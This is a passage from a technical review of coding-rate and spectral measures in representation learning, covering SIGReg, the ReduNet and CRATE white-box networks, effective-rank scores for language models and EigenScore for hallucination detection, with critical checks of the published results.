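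More recent methods push the features towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction. *LeJEPA* (2025) proves that this distribution minimises the worst-case error over later tasks, and tests its method on more than 60 network designs with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Its penalty, SIGReg, projects the batch onto random lines and compares each set of projections with a standard Gaussian. This constrains the distribution's shape as well as its covariance, whereas the coding rate and VICReg's penalty depend only on the covariance.

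However, SIGReg is poor at detecting small eigenvalues because the variance along a random line is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, calculate the effect for Gaussian features that use 48 of 64 dimensions. The variance differs between random lines with a standard deviation of about 0.10, compared with about 0.09 from sampling error in a batch of 256. Larger batches make the missing dimensions easier to detect, but more lines do not. When they optimised batches within 48 dimensions to lower SIGReg, its test accepted every batch as isotropic. It still accepted 90% of batches when they used 32 dimensions.

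The coding rate would distinguish the 48-dimensional batches. If we scale the features to an average squared length of 1 and set ε² = 0.5, a batch of 256 isotropic Gaussian vectors has a rate of about 48.2 bits. A batch with the same total variance but confined to 48 dimensions has a rate of at most 45.0 bits.

According to *VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026), SIGReg's gradient also vanishes as the features collapse. To restore it, they add a penalty on each coordinate's standard deviation, as in VICReg. SIGReg can still widen the spectrum in practice. When *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) added SIGReg to I-JEPA, another self-supervised method, the effective rank rose from 107 to 186. In the same study, VICReg's penalties made training unstable in both runs.

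### More bits and better features

Preventing collapse does not guarantee good features. Like rate reduction on unlabelled photographs, the SimDINO loss has no term that pulls the vectors of different cat pictures together. With enough photographs, the loss would be almost as low as possible if each photograph had its own random unit vector, shared by all its views. Good features therefore depend on the crops and the design of the network, which make it easier to learn similar vectors for similar photographs than to memorise random ones.

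SimDINO's loss also measures the coding rate of different features from those that later tasks use. It uses the 256 outputs of a small projector that users discard after training, while the accuracy tests use the projector's input features. In the rerun by Zaher and colleagues, these input features had a lower effective rank with SimDINO than with DINO, although only SimDINO's loss includes a coding rate.

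A more even spectrum accompanies better accuracy in some comparisons. Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths of the features and the angles between them. On a small version of ImageNet with 64-dimensional features, this raised the participation ratio, another soft count of directions, from about 40 to between 49 and 53. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same change raised accuracy from 78.9% to 81.0%. But on the full ImageNet, they list DINO at 78.2% after 400 epochs with ViT-B, ahead of VISReg at 75.7% and their own best method at 76.7%, which both control the spread explicitly.

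Raising the weight of the rate term can also make features worse. In BITS, retrieval precision after ten epochs was 0.2 with a weight of 0.05, 10.5 with 0.1, 7.2 with 0.2 and 1.1 with 0.5. These are early results for a different agreement loss, but they show that a rate term can need careful tuning. The version of BITS that resets its layer had the highest effective rank and accuracy of the four methods on ImageNet, but the lowest accuracy on iNat2019. It also came last on the study's three other specialised collections, which contain birds, food and plants.

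## Measuring the layers of ReduNet and CRATE

SimDINO uses the coding rate to train a standard transformer. Researchers have also used coding scores to design the layers of a network. Gradient ascent improves a score through many small changes to the features, and a deep network also changes its features in many steps, one per layer. In a method called unrolling, each layer is built to perform one step of gradient ascent on a coding score. Each layer is therefore designed to raise the score, and we can check whether it does by computing the score after every layer.

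*ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) unrolled the rate reduction ΔR, the objective of MCR². *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) unrolled a related score and obtained CRATE, a network that closely resembles a transformer. Both papers call their networks "white boxes" because each layer has a stated mathematical purpose.

### One ReduNet layer

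With natural logarithms, the gradient of ΔR with respect to the features Z_j of class j is

E Z_j − (m_j/m) C_j Z_j, where

E = a(I + aZZᵀ)⁻¹ with a = d/(mε²), and

C_j = a_j(I + a_jZ_jZ_jᵀ)⁻¹ with a_j = d/(m_jε²).

The operator E comes from the coding rate of all the features. Along a principal direction with variance λᵢ, it multiplies a vector by a/(1 + dλᵢ/ε²). Adding EZ to the features therefore stretches low-variance directions by a larger factor than high-variance ones, which expands the features as a whole. C_j does the same for the principal directions of class j, but the layer subtracts its output. This mostly removes the part of a vector outside the high-variance directions of its class, which compresses the class. The layer then rescales every vector to length 1.

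Suppose two classes have one vector each, 60° apart in a plane, and ε² = 0.5. The rate reduction is 0.339 bits. One layer with a step size of 0.5 increases the angle to 71° and the rate reduction to 0.390 bits. The maximum, at 90°, is 0.424 bits.

This calculation uses the labels to decide which C_j applies to which vector, but a new image has no label. ReduNet uses a softmax to estimate the probability that z belongs to class j, which is proportional to exp(−s‖C_jz‖) for a constant s. The estimate works because C_jz is short when z lies in the subspace of class j. In the example with s = 1, each vector gets a probability of 0.94 for its own class. The published algorithm also uses these estimates for the training images, so a layer only approximates the gradient step even on those images.

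Chan and colleagues compute E and every C_j directly from the training features that reach the layer, so the network needs no back-propagation, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce a loss. They also show that the operators become convolutions, the standard operation of image networks, if the classification must not change when an image shifts.

### ReduNet on handwritten digits

Chan and colleagues computed ΔR after each layer and found that it rose with depth. In one test, they built a 40-layer network from 100 MNIST digits, and ΔR rose both on those digits and on 100 new ones. Gradient ascent with a suitable step size should raise ΔR on the training images, so that increase mainly confirms that the approximations are good enough. The increase on new images is more informative, because their labels play no part in the calculation.

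They then tested the accuracy of a 30-layer version on 10,000 digits. The network built from 500 images without back-propagation reached 89.8%. Training the same design from random weights, with back-propagation on the full training set, gave 93.2%. Starting back-propagation from the constructed weights gave 97.8%. The constructed weights were thus a useful starting point, but back-propagation with a cross-entropy loss changed the layers of the best network, so those layers are no longer defined as gradient steps on ΔR.

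ReduNet is also hard to scale. Each layer needs one d × d matrix for the whole dataset and one for each class. For 1,000 classes and d = 384 features, that is about 148 million numbers per layer, and the basic method sometimes needs hundreds of layers. In a longer version of the CRATE paper, Yu and colleagues say that direct implementations of ReduNet have not been competitive on large, realistic tasks.

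### Sparse rate reduction

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. Each layer uses attention to let the tokens exchange information, then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron to process each token separately. CRATE replaces both parts with steps meant to improve a coding score for the tokens of one image. These N tokens are the columns of Z, which in ReduNet were the features of many images.

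Tokens have no class labels, so Yu and colleagues replace the classes with K learned subspaces. The columns of U_k are perpendicular unit vectors that span subspace k, which has p dimensions. The sparse rate reduction is

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀, with Rᶜ(Z) = Σ R(U_kᵀZ).

R(Z) is the coding rate of all the tokens, Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates of their projections onto the K subspaces, and ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in Z. A high score requires tokens that are spread out as a whole, compact within the subspaces and sparse (mostly zeros). The ‖Z‖₀ term is needed because coding rates do not change under rotation, so they cannot favour sparse coordinates.

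The difference R − Rᶜ is not a rate reduction in the earlier sense, because Rᶜ counts every token in every subspace and allows an error of ε² in each. If the subspaces are perpendicular and fill the space, the total error allowed is K times that of R. With the same tolerance per coordinate, Rᶜ could never be smaller than R.

### The attention step

The first half of a CRATE layer should lower Rᶜ. With Y_k = U_kᵀZ and c = p/(Nε²), the exact gradient step of size κ is

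Z − κc Σ U_kY_k(I + cY_kᵀY_k)⁻¹.

This is expensive, because every layer would have to invert K matrices. Yu and colleagues simplify it to

(1 − κc)Z + κc² Σ U_kY_k softmax(Y_kᵀY_k).

The softmax turns the inner products between tokens into weights that add up to 1, and each token then receives a weighted average of the others. Ordinary attention has the same form but uses three separate matrices to compute the two sides of the inner product and the vectors that are averaged. CRATE uses U_kᵀ for all three, with one attention head per subspace. The CRATE network trained on ImageNet differs from the exact step in five ways.

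| Exact step | CRATE | When the change is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| (I + cY_kᵀY_k)⁻¹ | I − cY_kᵀY_k | The variance in every direction is far below the noise variance ε²/p |
| Inner products Y_kᵀY_k | Their softmax | No general condition; the aim is to compare each token mainly with similar ones |
| Σ U_kU_kᵀZ | Z | The subspaces are perpendicular and fill the space |
| (1 − κc)Z | Z | κc is small, or a later step fixes the scale |
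| Output through c[U₁, …, U_K] | Output through a free trainable matrix W | Training happens to keep W close to the original |

The first change can reverse the direction of the step. Let x be the ratio of variance to noise variance along some direction in a subspace. The exact step multiplies the tokens' component along that direction by 1 − κc/(1 + x), which shrinks it. The approximation multiplies it by 1 − κc(1 − x), which enlarges it when x is above 1. The fourth change removes −κcZ, the only part of the simplified step that shrinks the tokens.

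### The sparsifying step

The second half of the layer should raise R(Z) and reduce the number of nonzero entries. The gradient of R also requires a matrix inverse, so Yu and colleagues avoid computing it. They introduce a trainable d × d matrix D, called a dictionary, and look for sparse tokens that give the current tokens when multiplied by D. If D is a rotation, the new tokens have the same coding rate as the old ones, so the layer only has to make them sparser.

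Minimising a count of nonzero entries is difficult, so they minimise the sum of absolute values instead, require all entries to be non-negative, and penalise errors in reconstructing the current tokens. They then take a single step of a standard algorithm for this problem, called ISTA:

Z_new = ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ).

Subtracting the constant ηλ, where η is the step size, pushes small positive entries below zero, and ReLU then sets all negative entries to zero. D only approximates a rotation, and one step does not solve the problem.

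As a result, neither half of a CRATE layer is designed to raise R(Z), the term meant to prevent collapse. On ImageNet, back-propagation adjusts U, W and D to reduce cross-entropy rather than to improve the score, so any pressure to keep the tokens distinct comes from the classification task.

### Accuracy against vision transformers

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and ordinary vision transformers (ViT) on ImageNet for 150 epochs and then fine-tuned them on smaller datasets.

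| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% | 78.9% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% | 82.7% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% | 83.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% | 81.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% | 83.2% |

"White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction" describes CRATE's accuracy as similar to ViT's at equal size. That is fair for CRATE-Base and ViT-Small, which are 1.6 points apart on ImageNet. At the smallest size the gap is 4.8 points, and ViT-Tiny slightly outperforms a CRATE with more than 13 times as many parameters. These 2023 results come from short training runs with little data augmentation, so they show that the design works but are little evidence of its limits.

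The longer paper later extended the design to filling in hidden parts of images, DINO training, and language models in the style of BERT and GPT-2. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) describes a variant called the Token Statistics Transformer, whose attention takes time proportional to the number of tokens instead of its square. The same paper addresses the mismatch between CRATE's layers and its training loss by pretraining a white-box transformer with LeJEPA, which encourages equal variance in every direction, similar to the effect of R(Z).

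### Measurements across the layers

Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ after each attention step and the share of nonzero entries after each sparsifying step, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. In trained networks of all four sizes, both measures usually fell from layer to layer. The share of nonzero entries rose in the last layer, an increase they attribute to the classifier that follows. Untrained networks did not lower either measure effectively, and the decrease became clearer with training. Buchanan and colleagues state the result more strongly, writing that each layer "consistently" lowers both measures.

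The measurements support the claim that trained CRATE networks compress and sparsify their tokens, but they don't show that the attention step does the compressing. Tokens also pass through a sparsifying step between successive measurements of Rᶜ, and each layer has its own subspaces, so the values at different layers don't come from the same function. The two measured terms also leave out R(Z), so a network that shrank every token to zero would have the best possible values of both.

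Hu, Zou and Xu (*An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, 2024) tested the attention step on its own. They passed 196 random Gaussian tokens with 384 dimensions through 12 attention steps, with six random subspaces per layer, and measured Rᶜ against the same subspaces before and after each step. Rᶜ rose at every step. The exact gradient step lowered Rᶜ, as it should, but the version with only the first approximation raised it. If the tokens have unit variance, x averages 196 in this experiment, far outside the range where that approximation holds.

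Part of this increase may occur because the attention step makes the tokens larger. Suppose the tokens have x = 3 in one direction and x = 1 in another, so that Rᶜ is 1.5 bits. With κ = c = 1 and no softmax, the attention step raises Rᶜ to 3.97 bits. But it enlarges the stronger direction more, so rescaling the tokens to their original total squared length lowers Rᶜ to 1.31 bits, less than at the start. CRATE normalises each token before the sparsifying step, but the experiment does not. The attention step could therefore still compress the tokens relative to their size, even though it raises Rᶜ as defined.

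### Four versions of CRATE

Hu and colleagues compared CRATE with three versions that have no free output matrix. CRATE-C uses the subspace matrices for the output, as in the derivation. CRATE-N subtracts the attention term instead of adding it, to make the step reduce Rᶜ. CRATE-T uses the transpose of the output matrix, which the derivation doesn't justify but which works well. They also tried an identity matrix and a fixed random matrix as the output matrix.

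| Version | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | 3.94 | 76.9% |
| Fixed random output | 3.94 | 80.7% |
| CRATE-N | 3.94 | 81.5% |
| Identity output | 3.94 | 83.2% |
| CRATE-T | 3.94 | 85.5% |
| CRATE | 5.71 | 86.7% |

Hu and colleagues also computed the negative of the sparse rate reduction, λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R, at every layer of CRATE, CRATE-C, CRATE-N and CRATE-T. Lower values are better. In untrained 12-layer networks, the value fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. It fell even in versions whose attention step should raise Rᶜ, and they suggest that the ReLU also contributes to compression. During training, the value rose at nearly every layer. They conjecture that the untrained networks compress too much and that training restores useful information.

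This is hard to reconcile with the report by Yu and colleagues that training makes the layers better at their task. The studies used different datasets and measured different quantities, and a network's values can be higher at every layer yet still fall from one layer to the next. The two findings cannot both support the simple view that training improves the score.

The weighting of the terms also matters. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1. With 196 tokens of dimension 384, there are 75,264 entries, so the sparsity term can be as large as 7,526. For Gaussian tokens with unit variance and their setting of c = 1, Rᶜ is about 980 nats and R about 730. Setting 3.3% of the entries to zero would lower the sparsity term by about the difference between the two. The measured fall over the first nine layers may therefore come mostly from zeros created by the ReLU.

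### Predicting generalisation

Even if CRATE does not optimise the score, the score might still predict how well a network generalises. Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of the four versions, two batch sizes, two learning rates, two widths and two dropout settings (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training). They used no data augmentation and stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01. They averaged the score over all layers and compared it with the generalisation gap (the validation loss minus the training loss).

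The table gives Kendall's τ for this measure and three of the 22 alternatives tested. The margin is how far the correct class's score exceeds the others. The sharpness-based measure depends on how much random change to the weights the network tolerates, and the path norm combines the sizes of the weights along all paths from input to output. The last two columns compare only networks that share all settings except version.

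| Measure | τ, width 384 | τ, width 768 | Versions only, width 384 | Versions only, width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse rate reduction | 0.445 | 0.407 | 0.714 | 0.375 |
| Inverse margin | 0.415 | 0.173 | 0.238 | −0.208 |
| Sharpness | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.455 | 0.573 |
| Path norm | −0.191 | −0.415 | −0.286 | −0.500 |

Sparse rate reduction has the highest overall correlation at both widths. A τ of 0.445 means it orders about 72% of pairs correctly, which is unlikely to be chance. But its lead over the inverse margin at width 384 is only about seven pairs out of more than 460. At width 768, if we average the correlations from varying one setting at a time, sharpness scores higher than sparse rate reduction, at 0.409 against 0.313.

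Hu and colleagues call this relationship causal, which a correlation cannot establish. At width 384, the measure does best at ranking the four versions, but there are only four, however many times they repeat the comparison with other settings. They report the two widths separately, so the study does not show whether the score can rank networks of different widths, and their main results are at the width where the correlations were more prominent. They removed the layer normalisation before computing the measures, which changes the features, and coding rates depend strongly on scale. If they kept λ at 0.1, the correlation may come largely from sparsity. Testing the number of nonzero entries separately would settle this, but they did not include it among the alternatives.

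### Adding the score to the loss

If better values of the measure cause better generalisation, training a model to improve the measure should help it generalise. Hu and colleagues added the measure to the cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.001, the best of five values they tried. To save time, they applied it to one layer at a time.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | CRATE-C | CRATE-N | CRATE-T | CRATE |
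|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 76.87% | 81.52% | 85.49% | 86.67% |
| Score added at layer 2 | 77.75% | 82.41% | 85.84% | 87.03% |
| Score added at layer 6 | 77.48% | 80.83% | 85.22% | 87.02% |
| Score added at layer 12 | 77.61% | 81.91% | 85.52% | 86.79% |
| Score added at a random layer | 75.19% | 79.66% | 84.27% | 85.36% |

At the last layer, accuracy rose for all four versions on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with gains of 0.1 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-10, CRATE-T correctly classified only three more images out of 10,000, and CRATE only 12 more. The table gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs. Choosing a random layer at each step lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points, more than any fixed layer raised it. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of a causal link.

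### Does the score explain why CRATE works?

The coding score may explain how the networks work, because Yu and colleagues derived a design close to a transformer from it, and the trained networks had several of the properties that the derivation assumes or predicts. The tokens became sparser and more compact with depth, and the learned subspaces were approximately perpendicular.

If the score explained the accuracy, however, versions more faithful to it should tend to do better. CRATE-N beats CRATE-C by 4.7 points, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence for the score, but replacing the output matrix with the identity, which has no basis in the score, helps more. On ImageNet, restoring the derived output matrix in CRATE-Base cut accuracy from 70.8% to 63.3%. Yu and colleagues also tested a sparsifying step with a more rigorous derivation, which reached 68.6%. The free output matrix's extra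 parameters may account for part of its advantage, but CRATE-T comes within 1.2 points of CRATE on CIFAR-10 without them.

The evidence fits better with the view that sparse rate reduction inspired a workable design, but that the design's accuracy depended on changes the score does not justify. The correlation study cannot refute this view, because all 64 networks are 12-layer versions of CRATE trained on one small dataset. Hu and colleagues note that the score is not properly defined for an ordinary transformer, because its separate attention matrices do not specify a single set of subspaces. The score therefore cannot explain why ViT-Tiny does better than CRATE-Tiny. The coding rate R(Z) does not require subspaces, so researchers can compute it at any layer of any transformer, including a language model.

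## Scoring language models and their answers by the spread of hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one vector per token, called a hidden state. In a layer of width 4,096, a sentence of 20 tokens gives a matrix Z with 4,096 rows and 20 columns. The coding rate can be computed from Z with no other data. Researchers have used the spread of hidden states to compare models and layers, and to judge whether an answer is likely to be false.

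### Several scores from one spectrum

Most of this work replaces the coding rate with related measures that depend on the same eigenvalues. The covariance determinant is the product of these eigenvalues. Matrix entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. The effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, computed with natural logarithms. It is the soft count of directions that Zaher and colleagues used to compare SimDINO with DINO, and it equals 1 when all the variance lies along one line and r when the variance is divided equally among r directions.

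The two three-dimensional spectra that changed places under the coding rate show how far these scores can disagree.

| Score | Spectrum 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 | Spectrum 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rate at ε² = 0.5 (bits) | 2.03 | 1.95 |
| Coding rate at ε² = 0.001 (bits) | 13.01 | 13.85 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.00245 | 0.008 |
| Matrix entropy (bits) | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Effective rank | 2.10 | 1.89 |

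Effective rank has no tolerance ε, so it always ranks the spectrum with two strong directions higher. The coding rate gives the same ranking at the loose tolerance and the opposite ranking at the strict one, where it behaves like the determinant. The scores treat small eigenvalues differently. The direction with 1% of the variance adds only 0.07 bits to the matrix entropy but lowers the log-determinant by 6.64 bits. Effective rank also does not depend on scale, so doubling every feature leaves it unchanged.

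"Effective rank" can mean two different numbers. One is computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance, as in the table, and the other from the singular values of the feature matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes a spectrum more even, so the effective rank rises to 2.44 for the first spectrum and 2.63 for the second, which now ranks above the first. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that effective rank is at most the exponential of matrix entropy. The inequality reverses with singular values, since the first spectrum's effective rank of 2.44 is greater than its exponential of matrix entropy, 2.10.

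### How much training lowers the effective rank

In *Diff-eRank*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a language model by how much training has reduced the effective rank of its hidden states. They reason that training removes redundant information, so the token vectors should end up in fewer directions. The score for one sentence takes four steps:

1. Run the sentence through the trained model and collect the hidden states from which it predicts the next tokens.
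2. Subtract the mean vector and rescale each vector to length 1.
3. Compute the effective rank of the covariance.
4. Repeat this with an untrained copy of the model, and subtract the trained value from the untrained one.

For a whole dataset, the calculation averages the sentences' matrix entropies before taking the exponential. The experiments tested the score on OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science. Reduced loss is the fall in cross-entropy from the untrained to the trained model.

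| OPT model | Diff-eRank, PIQA | Reduced loss, PIQA | Accuracy, PIQA | Diff-eRank, OpenBookQA | Reduced loss, OpenBookQA | Accuracy, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 4.65 | 6.47 | 61.9% | 1.41 | 5.73 | 27.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 6.29 | 6.93 | 71.4% | 2.14 | 6.14 | 33.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 6.77 | 7.00 | 73.3% | 2.34 | 6.20 | 37.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 6.95 | 7.08 | 75.6% | 2.28 | 6.26 | 36.0% |
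| 13 billion | 7.27 | 7.07 | 76.7% | 3.03 | 6.24 | 36.6% |

On PIQA, Diff-eRank ranks the models in the same order as accuracy. On OpenBookQA, it misorders one of the ten pairs of models, while reduced loss misorders three. Ranking the models by size would misorder two, so Diff-eRank adds little information beyond model size.

Larger models also have wider hidden states, with 5,120 numbers in the largest OPT model here and 768 in the smallest. Random vectors are closer to perpendicular when they have more dimensions, which raises the effective rank of the untrained model. For 20 independent random vectors, the extra width adds only about 0.2 to the effective rank, too little to explain the rise from 1.41 to 3.03 on OpenBookQA.

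A test on newer models gave a weaker result. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models from the OPT, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the newest of them from 2024. The Spearman correlation between Diff-eRank and the average score on six benchmarks of factuality, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge was 0.49, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely. The correlation between random rankings of 18 models has a standard deviation of 0.24, so there is probably some relationship, but it would not help much in choosing a model.

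Model families split text into tokens differently, which may be part of the problem. The centred vectors of a sentence with T tokens have an effective rank of at most T − 1, so the effective rank can fall further in a model that splits the same sentence into more tokens.

### Profiles across the layers

Skean and colleagues measured every layer, not just the last. They used each layer's hidden states as features for 32 text classification, clustering and ranking tasks. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token; BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides; and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

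Skean and colleagues also computed the matrix entropy of the token vectors within each prompt. In Pythia it fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the end, and the dip was deeper in larger versions. By measuring entropy inside the layers, they found that most of the fall came from the residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input. Among image networks, AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, also had a dip in entropy and was most accurate in the middle layers, while four networks with other training objectives became more accurate all the way to the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that the dip comes from learning to predict the next element, in both text and images.

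The dip in entropy may not explain why middle layers give better features, because BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last one, although its entropy stays high throughout. For Pythia, Skean and colleagues report strong correlations between all their measures and performance across the layers. But they use distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and has no sign, so it cannot show whether high or low entropy accompanies good performance. Two of the measures with the strongest correlations also compare altered copies of the same text, a comparison that the spectrum of a single prompt does not include.

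Entropy can also fall for reasons other than better features. When Skean and colleagues repeated tokens in a prompt, the entropy of the middle layers fell, as expected with redundant input. Qwen2.5-Math, which had further training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, had higher entropy than the base Qwen2.5. If this difference also holds in the last layer, the extra training would worsen the model's Diff-eRank score.

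### Coding cost at different depths

The entropy dip does not mean that the middle layers take the fewest bits to store. In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) studied models split across two devices, the first of which must send hidden states to the second. They cut each network at a chosen layer, trained a small neural compressor for the hidden states there, and counted the bits it used.

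When GPT-2 Small was split after the third of its 12 blocks, sending 150 bits per token between the two parts was enough to predict text as well as the uncompressed model, which sends 12,288. Splitting it at deeper layers required more bits for the same quality. A practical compressor can use only a limited set of probability distributions, and it needs extra bits for any structure they miss. This can raise the number of bits needed at later layers, even though they compute their output from earlier ones and so cannot contain more information about the input.

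For compressors that round features to steps of size 1, the bound on the cost is approximately

½ log₂((2πe)^K det Σ) bits,

where K is the number of coordinates and Σ their covariance. This is the differential entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance. It differs from the coding rate at a strict tolerance only by a constant that depends on K and ε, provided that every eigenvalue is positive. De Andrade and colleagues found that the determinant increased with depth in GPT-2, Pythia and a vision transformer, and decreased in ResNet-34, a convolutional image network. The measured cost did the same, and its average correlation with the determinant was 0.96.

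Within one network, any two quantities that rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly, so the ResNet, where both fall, is better evidence than the correlation of 0.96. The determinant is also a rough estimate, because the researchers multiplied only a subset of the estimated eigenvalues. The determinant of the full sample covariance is zero, since GPT-2's representation of a 512-token text has 393,216 coordinates and 1,000 texts can give at most 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues.

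Pythia's determinant rises with depth, while its matrix entropy dips in the middle layers. The studies used different versions of Pythia and different samples, but the scale of the hidden states alone could account for the difference. Doubling every coordinate raises the bound by 1 bit per coordinate, or 768 bits per token in GPT-2, but leaves the matrix entropy unchanged. Neither trend shows that features get better or worse. The vision transformer and the ResNet both classify images from their last layers, yet the number of bits needed rises towards the end of one and falls towards the end of the other.

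### The compression-hacking objection

Zang and colleagues raise a more direct objection to treating compression as a sign of quality. They measure compression as

C = −½ log det(Σ + αI),

where Σ is the covariance of the token vectors and α is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. Across the 18 models, the correlation of C with model size was 0.935, but its correlation with the average benchmark score was only 0.445. Within single families it did much better, with correlations of 0.829 for Qwen2.5, 0.886 for Llama 3 and 1.000 for OPT.

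A determinant can be small because a model organises its features compactly or because many directions have almost no variance. For example, if the spectrum is 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, C is 4.34 bits (ignoring α), and 3.32 of those bits come from the direction with 1% of the variance. A model could therefore look highly compressed because its vectors lie mostly along a few directions, a condition called anisotropy. Zang and colleagues call this effect compression hacking. They cite studies that link anisotropy to poorer performance.

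As evidence, they measured anisotropy as the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In each of four models, C rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this ratio. But both quantities depend on the smallest eigenvalues, so some of this relationship follows from how they are defined. If most eigenvalues are close to the smallest one, both C and the log ratio must rise as that value falls.

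The constant α may matter even more. A prompt with 100 tokens gives at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so in a model of width 4,096 at least 3,996 eigenvalues equal α. This would produce the flat tail of small eigenvalues that Zang and colleagues attribute to noise. With α = 0.001, each of these eigenvalues adds 4.98 bits to C. Llama 3.1 8B has 2,048 more dimensions than Llama 3.2 1B, so on short prompts its C would be about 10,200 bits higher because of width alone. That would explain why C rises so consistently with model size.

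The researchers propose three corrected scores.

| Score | Formula | Correlation with size | Correlation with benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original compression | C | 0.935 | 0.445 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ | 0.430 | 0.917 |
| Semantic coefficient of variation | (λ_max/λ_min) / C | 0.805 | 0.926 |
| Principal component smoothing | C of 0.1Σ + 0.9λ_max I | 0.708 | 0.965 |

Weighting each logarithm by its eigenvalue stops directions with almost no variance from dominating. But the result is essentially matrix entropy, which is high when the variance is spread out. If the correlation of 0.917 is positive, as the table shows, better models have a higher effective rank after training, whereas Diff-eRank gives higher scores to models with a lower one.

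Smoothing replaces every eigenvalue with a number between 0.9λ_max and λ_max, so the score depends almost entirely on the width and the largest eigenvalue. With a width of 4,096 and λ_max = 0.3, those two numbers contribute 3,557 bits, and the other eigenvalues can add at most 311 bits. The best of the corrected scores therefore mostly measures how dominant the main direction is.

The high correlations are also partly due to the choice of models. OPT is about two years older than the other families. If all six OPT models did worse on the benchmarks than the 12 newer ones, a score that only separated OPT from the rest would have a correlation of 0.82. The results reported for anisotropy are also inconsistent. According to the text, every score based on a single property has a correlation below 0.5, but the table lists 0.701 for anisotropy. Taken literally, the table also implies that models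 with more crowded features perform better, which contradicts the objection unless the table omits minus signs.

The arithmetic behind the objection still holds. Any log-determinant with a very small constant can be high or low because of directions that hardly affect the model's output. Comparing families by C would require at least holding the width fixed or counting only directions above a chosen tolerance.

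### Sampling several answers to one question

A user often wants to know whether a single answer is false, a problem that researchers call hallucination detection. A model that knows an answer should give roughly the same one each time, while a model that is guessing should vary. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure this variation with a log-determinant called EigenScore. They sample K = 10 answers to the question and take one vector from each, the hidden state of its last token in the middle layer. From each vector they subtract the average of its own coordinates. With the resulting vectors as the columns of Z, the score is

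E = (1/K) ln det(ZᵀZ + αI), with α = 0.001.

Chen and colleagues add α to keep the matrix at full rank, and interpret E as a differential entropy. It is also a coding rate up to scale and an additive constant. Taking α out of the K × K determinant gives a factor of α^K, and ZᵀZ and ZZᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so

E = ln α + (1/K) ln det(I + ZZᵀ/α) = ln α + (2 ln 2/K) R, with ε² = αd/K.

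R is the coding rate in bits at that distortion. For hidden states of width 4,096, ε² is 0.41 per vector. The constant α thus sets a tolerance, and changing it can change which question scores higher.

The coding rate of identical vectors is zero only if the mean answer is subtracted first. Without that step, ten identical vectors of length 1 have a rate of 6.64 bits, and longer vectors have a higher rate. EigenScore subtracts each vector's average coordinate instead of the mean answer, so it responds to the length of the hidden states as well as to disagreement among the answers.

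To see what the score counts, suppose answers with the same meaning have identical vectors of length 1, and answers with different meanings have perpendicular ones.

| Ten answers | EigenScore | Matrix entropy (bits) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | −5.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Nine the same, one different | −5.31 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| Two groups of five | −5.20 | 1 | 2 |
| All different | 0.00 | 3.32 | 10 |

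With such a small α, EigenScore mostly measures how many different answers occur, so one stray answer raises it almost as much as an even split does. Matrix entropy also depends on how often each answer occurs. In this idealised case it equals semantic entropy, a widely used score that groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes. Real answers with the same meaning differ in wording, so their vectors are not identical and the scores differ less sharply.

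### Detection results

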